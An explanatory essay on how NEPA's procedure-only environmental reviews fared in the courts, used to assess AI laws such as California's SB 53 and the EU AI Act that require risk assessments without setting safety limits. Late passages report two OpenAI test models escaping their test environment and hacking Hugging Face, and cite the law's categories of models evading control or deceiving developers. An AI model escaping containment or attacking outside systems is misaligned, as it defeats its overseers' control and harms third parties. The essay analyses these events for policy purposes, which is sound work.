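# What NEPA's History Implies for AI Risk Assessment Duties That Set No Safety Standard

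## What does NEPA require, and why is it called a procedural law?

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, is a United States federal law that requires government agencies to study the environmental effects of their larger projects, and publish the study, before they decide. President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, counts it as the first of several major environmental laws of the 1970s. Unlike most of the laws that followed, such as the Clean Water Act of 1972, which restricts what polluters may discharge, NEPA does not restrict environmental harm. It allows an agency to build a dam as long as the agency has first properly studied the damage the dam will do and published the findings.

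Several recent laws on artificial intelligence require companies that build or use AI systems to assess the risks and disclose some account of them, but set no level of risk that would stop a release. Agencies have worked under a similar duty in NEPA for more than fifty years, so there is a long record of how such duties turn out. Understanding that record requires some knowledge of NEPA's steps and of four court decisions.

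Section 101 of NEPA declares a policy that the federal government should "use all practicable means", consistent with other national concerns, to protect the environment. Section 102 prescribes a procedure. Senator Henry Jackson, the main sponsor, called the procedure "action-forcing", and he thought section 101 would amount to lofty declarations without it. Courts turned out to be unable to enforce any of section 101.

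### From proposal to decision

The duty begins with a proposal for a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Federal actions include projects that an agency funds or approves as well as those it builds. A private ski resort counts if it needs a permit to use national forest land, and so does a railway that needs a federal licence. NEPA does not apply to a project that involves no federal money, land or permit.

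The amount of study the agency must then do depends on the effects it expects. Congress wrote three levels of review into the statute in 2023, and the current text is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The lightest is the categorical exclusion, which covers classes of actions, such as routine maintenance, that the agency has already determined normally do no significant harm. These actions need no environmental document. The next level is the environmental assessment, a short public study for actions whose effects are probably not significant or whose significance is unknown. The agency then either makes a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or decides that a fuller study is necessary. Lawyers call the finding "mitigated" when it depends on changes that the agency or applicant has promised to make to the project.

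The fuller study is the environmental impact statement, or EIS, which the agency must prepare when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. The original statute, which governed all the cases below, listed five things for it to cover:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- the adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead
- the alternatives
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
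- any irreversible commitment of resources

Congress has since revised the wording. After decades of ever longer documents, it also limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish one. An agency can extend the deadline in consultation with the applicant. If the agency misses the deadline without an extension, the applicant can go to court.

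Some of NEPA's smaller rules matter for a comparison with companies that assess their own products. An agency may let the project's sponsor write the EIS, but it must supervise the work, evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for the contents. The agency doesn't have to commission new scientific research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. NEPA mostly requires agencies to gather and present information that is already available.

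The Uinta Basin Railway shows the sequence for a large project. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of a remote basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast and elsewhere, and in 2020 they applied to the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new track. According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Board published a draft EIS in October 2020, invited comment, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. It published the final EIS in August 2021 and approved the line that December, concluding that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm. During this process, an agency must also consult any other federal agency with legal authority over the environmental effects or special expertise in them.

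NEPA lets a project's sponsor go to court over a missed deadline. It has no matching clause for the project's opponents, who sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Scholars have debated whether Congress in 1970 expected courts to review compliance with NEPA at all.

### Calvert Cliffs and Strycker's Bay

NEPA's first big test came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants and had maintained before 1970 that it had no authority to consider their environmental effects. The commission took eleven months to write its NEPA rules, which were narrow. Staff would prepare an environmental statement for each plant, but the hearing board that reviewed the staff's recommendation would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. The resulting case was named for the site of a plant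 under construction on Chesapeake Bay, and the magazine Resources covered it in a report titled *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the case in July 1971, and a congressman promptly had the opinion reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1971).

Judge Skelly Wright rejected the Commission's argument that the statute required the environmental statement only to "accompany" a proposal through agency review. On that reading, he wrote, officials could satisfy Congress by passing along folders they never opened. He also rejected the idea that the hearing board could wait for objectors to raise environmental issues, since there won't always be an objector with the information, energy and money to challenge the staff. Congress, he wrote, had not meant NEPA to be a "paper tiger". He held that Section 102 created "judicially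 enforceable duties", and that courts had to reverse a decision that an agency reached without a full, good-faith weighing of environmental factors.

The Commission had also proposed to rely on other regulators' standards. If a state certified that a plant met the state's water quality limits, the Commission would not examine the plant's effects on water any further. Wright rejected that too, and his reason is relevant to any scheme that combines assessments with safety limits. A certifying agency checks whether the damage exceeds an allowable amount. NEPA requires the Commission to weigh whether the project's benefits justify the damage, even when the damage is below the limit. Meeting the limit is therefore a minimum condition for a licence and doesn't replace the weighing.

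Wright's opinion was much less strict about the agency's final choice. Section 101's policy was flexible, and a court "probably" could not reverse a decision on its merits unless the agency had struck the balance arbitrarily or had clearly given the environment too little weight. So a litigant could still hope to argue that an agency had studied the harm faithfully and then made an indefensible choice.

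In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences of a decision, a court's role under NEPA ends, and it cannot replace the agency's choice with its own. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had approved an urban renewal plan in Manhattan that included a high-rise with 160 apartments for low-income tenants, according to *Stryker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen*, a case summary from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. An appeals court had ruled that the department should have given determinative weight to environmental factors, including the crowding of low-income housing into one area, and should not have let the delay of moving to another site override them. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

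The ruling took away less than it might seem, because plaintiffs had not been winning such cases anyway. *Charting the Boundaries of NEPA's Substantive Mandate* (1980), a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, noted that no plaintiff had yet won a "substantive NEPA case", meaning one that challenged an agency's decision rather than its paperwork. Commentators had complained for years that the law lacked a substantive mandate, and the Court had now confirmed it.

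### The mule deer of the Methow Valley

The clearest illustration of the rule is a dispute over a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The mountain stands above the Methow Valley, which a trial court described as pristine. In 1978, Methow Recreation applied to build the resort on about 3,900 acres of the mountain and 1,165 acres of adjoining land it had bought. The resort needed a Forest Service permit, so the agency had to write an environmental impact statement (EIS). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes the EIS in some detail.

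The environmental impact statement ran to almost 150 pages and twelve appendices, and it compared five levels of development, from none to a resort with sixteen lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. The concern was deer, because the valley was the winter range and migration route of the state's largest migratory herd. Washington's Department of Game estimated that the affected area had more than 30,000 mule deer, warned that more than half of the herd could be lost, and expected state businesses to lose over $3 million a year as hunting declined. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent. It thought the ski runs themselves would do little harm and that most of the damage would come from houses and shops built on private land nearby. It printed the state's higher estimate next to its own.

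Zoning, tax incentives, conservation easements and the purchase of key tracts of land could all protect the deer, but most of these steps were up to the county and the state, and the Forest Service could not order either to take them. The Service recommended the second-largest option, with sixteen lifts and room for 8,200 skiers, and in July 1984 the regional forester approved a permit. The permit did not yet allow construction, which required further environmental analysis.

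Four organisations challenged the decision. The magistrate who tried the case upheld the EIS, finding that its treatment of remedies offered "more—not much more—but more than a mere listing". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. It read NEPA as requiring agencies to act to reduce the harm they cause, so the Forest Service had to develop real measures before it issued a permit. It also held that if the agency could not get enough information to judge the effect on the herd, it had to write a "worst case analysis".

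All nine justices disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Forest Service would not have violated NEPA by deciding that downhill skiing justified the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent or even 100 percent of the deer, provided it had followed the procedure first. No one in the case had predicted the loss of the whole herd. Stevens chose that figure to show that the size of the harm does not affect whether a decision is lawful under NEPA, which "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

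He contrasted it with two other statutes. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. The Department of Transportation Act lets the government run a transport project through a public park only if there is no prudent and feasible alternative. Under either law, a factual finding can stop a project. Mule deer had no such protection, and according to the EIS, no threatened or endangered species was at risk.

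*Robertson* also held that an agency must discuss remedies in reasonable detail, because nobody can judge how serious a harm is without knowing how easily it could be put right, but need not adopt any of them. The worst-case requirement had come from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw NEPA. The Council dropped it in 1986, after critics objected that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. It instead asked agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to describe remote but severe outcomes if scientific opinion, rather than conjecture, supported the description. The Court accepted the change and held that NEPA itself had never required a worst-case analysis.

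### Seven County and the deference that courts now owe

After *Robertson*, opponents could challenge a project under NEPA only by showing that the study was inadequate. Such a challenge could still overturn an approval, as it did for the Utah railway. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have looked harder at the extra oil drilling the line would encourage in the basin and the extra refining at the far end. The court threw out both the EIS and the approval. Construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court took up the case.

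The Court reversed on 29 May 2025 by eight votes to none, with Justice Neil Gorsuch taking no part. All eight justices agreed on the result, but only five backed the majority opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for those five, described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and made that check considerably looser. In their view, courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail an EIS needs, which effects count as significant, which alternatives are feasible and how far down the chain of consequences to look. Courts should leave those choices alone if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency also need not study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, even where the project under review makes them foreseeable.

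The majority then said that a defect in an EIS does not necessarily undo the approval if there is no reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after analyzing more in the EIS. This rule is hard on opponents, because an agency that approved a project after weighing the harms it knew about can generally reply that further analysis would not have changed its decision.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry whatever lawful cargo customers bring them, and she concluded from this and from the Board's governing statute that the Board could not refuse a line because of what others would do with the oil. In her view, an agency need not study harms that it could not lawfully act on, and an agency with more authority to prevent a harm must analyze it more fully. Under the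 majority's approach, an agency that had such authority could still leave out a separate project's effects. The Board's authority was in dispute, because a dissenting member had argued that it could refuse the line.

The two opinions even disagree about the length of the EIS. Kavanaugh put it at 3,600 pages. Sotomayor replied in a footnote that the report itself was 600 pages and the rest was appendices and responses to comments. She also noted that the Board did estimate the greenhouse gas emissions that the additional oil could cause. Its estimate was between 0.04 and 0.1 percent of the world total, and the upper figure is about Sweden's share.

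Lawyers differ over how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard of review, modified it or announced a new one. In the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, two attorneys who welcome the ruling observe that the Supreme Court has never decided a NEPA case in favour of the challenger, so in one sense the outcome was nothing new. The ruling should have more effect in the lower courts, many of which had spent half a century enforcing the procedure rigorously, as Wright told them to. The majority kept the principle that courts can review NEPA compliance, but it summed up how they should do so in the single word "Deference", which leaves the duty procedural but makes it harder to enforce.

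### What makes a duty procedure-only

A procedure-only duty legally requires a decision-maker to analyse the effects of a proposed act and disclose the analysis, but no finding can make the act unlawful. One way to test a law is to imagine equally good studies reporting harms that range from trivial to catastrophic. If the decision-maker may lawfully go ahead in every case, the duty is procedure-only. If some level of harm would require it to stop or change the project, the law contains a substantive standard.

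Courts can enforce a procedural duty. An agency can lose a NEPA case for failing to assess how a ski resort would affect deer, but not for approving the resort despite the harm. If an environmental assessment finds a significant effect, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The agency must also follow other laws, including pollution limits and species protections, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to give a reasonable explanation for its actions.

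The Court in *Robertson* gave two purposes for the study. The first is to ensure that the agency has detailed information and considers it carefully, which should reveal overlooked harms before anyone commits money or starts building. The second is to inform the public. Publishing the study assures people that the agency has considered the environment, and it serves as a "springboard for public comment". It also warns other authorities in time for them to act, which mattered in the Methow Valley because the county could restrict building on the deer's winter range and the Forest Service could not.

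Both answers are claims about how officials and citizens will use information, and nothing in the law compels them to use it that way. Stevens nevertheless wrote that the procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", but he cited no evidence for this.

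## Which AI duties require a risk assessment but set no safety limit?

Lawmakers far outside environmental policy have shared Stevens's expectation that officials will take more care over a harm if they must write it down. An early descendant of the EIS in the US government was the privacy impact assessment. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete one before they build or buy a computer system that handles information about identifiable people. The agency records what data it will collect, why, with whom it will share them and how it will protect them. A senior official reviews the document, and the agency publishes it where practicable.

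No finding in a privacy impact assessment requires the agency to drop the system, and outsiders have found the duty harder to enforce than NEPA's. In 2017 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued because a presidential commission had begun collecting voter records without an assessment. The D.C. Circuit held that the group lacked standing because Congress wrote section 208 to protect the people whose data an agency collects, not to inform advocacy groups. The court ruled similarly in 2019 in the group's suit over the citizenship question planned for the census.

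The step from data to algorithms came soon afterwards. The law professor Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017, modelled on the EIS. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. Their concern was public agencies that used automated systems to help decide such things as who gets a benefit or where police patrol. They wanted each agency to do five things:

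- assess its own systems, existing and proposed, for unfairness and other harm
- give outside researchers a way to examine the systems over time
- tell the public about a system before acquiring it
- take public comments and answer them
- give affected people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use

AI Now proposed no maximum error rate or permitted level of bias. But the last item in its proposal went further than NEPA has gone since *Strycker's Bay*, because it would have let people contest the harmful use itself as well as the paperwork. Most later laws kept the self-assessment and some form of disclosure but dropped the public comment.

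### The main instruments

The table covers eight instruments. It uses California's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, and the developer is the organisation that made it.

| Instrument | Who must act, and when | What they write, and who may read it | Enforcement | Can a bad finding stop anything? |
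|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework; public report at each release; confidential summaries to the state on internal use | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Only if the developer's own framework provides for it |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | As in California |
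| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Much as in California | Public framework, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance; before first use | Fundamental rights impact assessment; the regulator gets the results, and public bodies post a summary | National authorities; each member state sets the penalty | Not by itself |
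| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports, mainly for the EU's AI Office | European Commission; up to 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the Commission steps in |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024, repealed before it took effect | Deployers of high-risk AI; yearly, and after a major change | Impact assessment, for the Attorney General on request | Attorney General; up to $20,000 per violation | Indirectly, through a duty of reasonable care |
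| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments, before an automated decision system goes live | Scored questionnaire, published online | Treasury Board; no fines | A higher score brings compulsory safeguards and sign-off |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who chooses to | Whatever the organisation decides to record | None | Advice only |

### Limits that developers write for themselves

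Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, which the other two states followed, on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover discrimination, privacy or ordinary product failures.

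A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, what mitigations follow, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also describe how the company reviews these matters before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. At or before each release, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes the kind of material it removed and why. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a less detailed report, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions.

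Suppose a large developer's assessment finds that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing the model on that ground. If the company's framework commits it to withhold such a model, then releasing it breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the framework only commits the company to have senior managers consider the finding, the company can lawfully release the model once they have done so. The statute requires the developer to describe how it approaches thresholds, but it doesn't set any threshold or require the developer to withhold a model that crosses one.

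The developer can also change its own limit without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. The closest equivalent in NEPA is the mitigated finding of no significant impact. But an agency that withdraws the mitigation commitments behind that finding has to write a full EIS, whereas a developer that weakens its framework only has to explain the change.

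SB 53 goes further than NEPA in making a voluntary promise enforceable and prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalties are small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for the "large" class of companies. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, and private citizens cannot sue for these penalties.

New York nearly set a safety limit. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website replaces the original article with one similar to California's law. The bill's statement of intent still says that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable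 risks. Like section 101 of NEPA, this statement precedes a set of procedures, and a prosecutor cannot enforce it.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, a summary by a government-affairs firm, the negotiations also lowered the fines and left the final act without third-party audits or whistleblower protection, but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The original bill had allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Large developers must also pay towards the cost of oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build products on someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers.

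Illinois brought back the outside audit in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law's scope and substance as very similar to the other two laws apart from the audit. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and the framework duty for large developers begin in January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower provisions. The auditor checks whether a company follows rules that the company wrote, so a company that fully complies with its own lax framework should pass.

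California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A panel that Newsom convened has since recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of dangerous systems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the proposals still need legislation.

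### Europe's two assessments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two separate assessment duties, and they fall on different people.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest to AI Now's proposal. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for instance in education, hiring, welfare or border control. Before using one, a public authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise the system, and what happens if the harm occurs. Private firms must do the same assessment if they provide public services, or if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An employer that screens job applicants with AI usually doesn't have to do one, although the system is high-risk.

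The deployer sends the results to the national regulator on a standard form. A deployer that is a public authority also enters a summary in an EU database, which is public except for a section on policing and migration. Article 27 has no rule on what must happen after a grave finding. Breaching Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of violations that can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, so the penalty depends on each country's own rules. The Act separately lets regulators order that a high-risk system be changed or withdrawn if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and an assessment could alert them to such a system. Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

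Article 55 concerns the largest general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must test them, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate concerns outcomes, so this is more than a reporting rule, but the Act doesn't define how much risk may remain. A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 partly addresses this. Companies that sign it agree to decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as companies do in California, and not to proceed if a model exceeds that level.

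Europe differs from the American states in what the regulator may do next. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require mitigation where it has serious and substantiated concerns. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

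### Colorado's assessment, which never began

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It covered AI used in "consequential decisions" on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and it required most deployers to complete an impact assessment every year. It also required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that completed its assessments and other paperwork was legally presumed to have used such care, so the assessment's legal effects mostly favoured the company that wrote it.

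Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators could not agree on amendments and postponed it to 30 June (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, 2026). On 9 April, xAI sued to block it on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint two weeks later. Both sides in the xAI case then asked for a pause, and a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement, HR Dive (2026) reported. The order gave xAI 28 days after any replacement law to seek an injunction or amend its claim.

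Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the annual impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty to report problems to the state, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Developers must now give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must tell consumers that an automated tool is involved. A person who receives an adverse decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

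The new law does less to make companies think about harm in advance, but it gives individuals something they can use. Under the 2024 act, a rejected applicant could not read the impact assessment, which went to the Attorney General on request. Colorado has kept AI Now's idea of a route to challenge decisions but dropped the assessment that was supposed to support it.

### Canada's score and the American voluntary framework

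Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies only to federal departments. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit, must first complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. Level I (up to 25 percent of the maximum score) means little or no effect on people, and Level IV (above 75 percent) means very serious and irreversible effects.

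The level then automatically determines the safeguards. At Levels I and II the system may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Higher levels also require stricter outside review, fuller explanations to the people affected and more senior approval, which at Level IV comes from the Treasury Board. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available marks for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. A system with a raw score of 55 percent would then drop from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

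A bad finding in Canada therefore changes what the department may lawfully do, whereas an EIS under NEPA never does. But no score forbids a system outright. The safeguards govern how decisions are made and do not limit how much harm they may cause, and the department fills in the questionnaire about its own project. A department that ignores the directive faces internal administrative consequences, but no fine or statutory regulator.

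The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary but more bluntly worded. It sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises that where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent severe harm, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Colorado's 2024 act would have given the framework some legal weight by accepting it as a basis for a company's risk programme, but the state repealed the act.

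### The 10²⁶ line

The American state laws depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold began to look badly chosen on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far less. In early 2025, Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger, according to the blogger Willison.

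SB 53 counts computation cumulatively, adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A base model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, followed by 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the threshold. Anthropic's figures seem to use a similar count. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figures include training after the base model. The EU Act's preamble also counts the computation that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, which California's list does not mention.

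When a model's compute count is low, the company's duties depend on its other models. A developer that has never trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 places no duty on it, however capable its models are. Anthropic is probably not in that position. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov reads Kaplan's word "most" as leaving room for the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. His reading is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one.

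A company with one model above the threshold and ten below it counts as a frontier developer, and it must publish a framework if its revenue is large enough. But the framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal use and safety incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. The company may release the other ten without publishing any risk assessment. If one of them escaped the company's control and injured somebody, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

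If a company chooses to cover smaller models in its framework, SB 53's duty to comply with the framework probably would not extend to them. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and it defines catastrophic risks as risks from frontier models. A broken promise about a smaller model would fall under general consumer law.

The gap widens over time. If, for example, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2025 while staying well below the threshold.

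NEPA sets no fixed threshold, so the agency has to judge whether each project's effects will be significant. Even the categorical exclusions allow for extraordinary circumstances in which a normally harmless kind of action needs a closer look. SB 53 uses a numerical threshold instead. This avoids disputes over which models are dangerous enough to assess, but the law has no provision for assessing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

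The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, and can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them.

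Outsiders cannot easily tell which models SB 53 covers. Companies usually keep the amount of training computation secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged, and a transparency report need not include it. When a company releases a model without a report, the public can't tell whether the model was below the computation threshold or the company broke the law.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ trigger for a failure that July. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The law did not require OpenAI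 to report the hack, and the public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it.

After the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for break-ins at other organisations, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

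The statute mostly supports the officials. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third, harm from a catastrophic risk, counts only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that an escape from a test environment is an incident of the fourth kind, but on the state's reading it was not. Under that reading, a hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion would go unreported even if the model had used 10²⁷ operations, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not close this gap unless the legislature also rewrote the definition of an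 incident.

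## Did NEPA's assessments change what agencies decided?

Justice Stevens wrote in 1989 that NEPA's procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decide. Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, had taken the opposite view in *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973). He called the faith in procedural reform "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil" and wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that officials decide better when they must write out their reasons.

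Neither man had much data, and good data are still scarce. A proper test would compare similar projects that did and didn't go through NEPA review, but the law has applied to nearly every large federal project since 1970. Agencies also don't keep a complete list of their NEPA decisions. Researchers have had to rely on unusual cases in which some decisions escaped review, and on comparisons between the first and last versions of the same project.

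Stories about how agencies behaved before 1970 can't replace a control group. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb 2026) describes the oil spill that helped bring about NEPA. County officials and residents objected to oil drilling in the Santa Barbara Channel in California, but the federal government issued permits anyway, in Union Oil's case without a hearing on its platform. The government also gave the company a waiver to line its well with 239 feet of protective steel casing instead of the 300 feet that federal rules required. The well blew out in January 1969 and spilled more than three million gallons. NEPA would have required the government to publish a study and answer the objections first, but not to refuse the waiver. The law also doesn't guarantee a study of every risky well. In 2009 regulators approved BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical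 exclusion, and that well blew out a year later.

### Decisions with and without a review

A disagreement between two courts created the nearest thing to a control group. The Endangered Species Act requires the government to map the "critical habitat" of a protected species. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1995 that NEPA doesn't apply to these maps, and in 1996 the Tenth Circuit, whose territory includes Colorado, New Mexico and Utah, ruled that it does. The Fish and Wildlife Service then did NEPA reviews of the maps for species in the Tenth Circuit's states and skipped them elsewhere. *Does NEPA Help or Harm ESA Critical Habitat Designations?* (Ruple, Tanana and Williams, 2020) measured how much 643 habitat designations from 1999 to 2017 changed between the proposal and the final rule.

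The researchers found little evidence of a difference. Average habitat area shrank by 15.9 percent in the group with NEPA review and by 23.4 percent in the group without. If NEPA had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 60 percent of the time (p = 0.60). Only one of their four tests gave a significant result. It concerned rivers and streams, which the agency measures by length, and appeared only after the researchers sorted the changes into six size groups.

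This is a weak test of NEPA. Only 24 of the reviewed designations had usable figures for area, and only 14 for length. More importantly, the Endangered Species Act already requires public notice, a comment period, a hearing on request and consideration of the economic effects, so the NEPA review mostly repeated work the agency already had to do. The result suggests that an assessment duty adds little where another law demands a similar effort, but it is limited evidence about projects such as dams or motorways.

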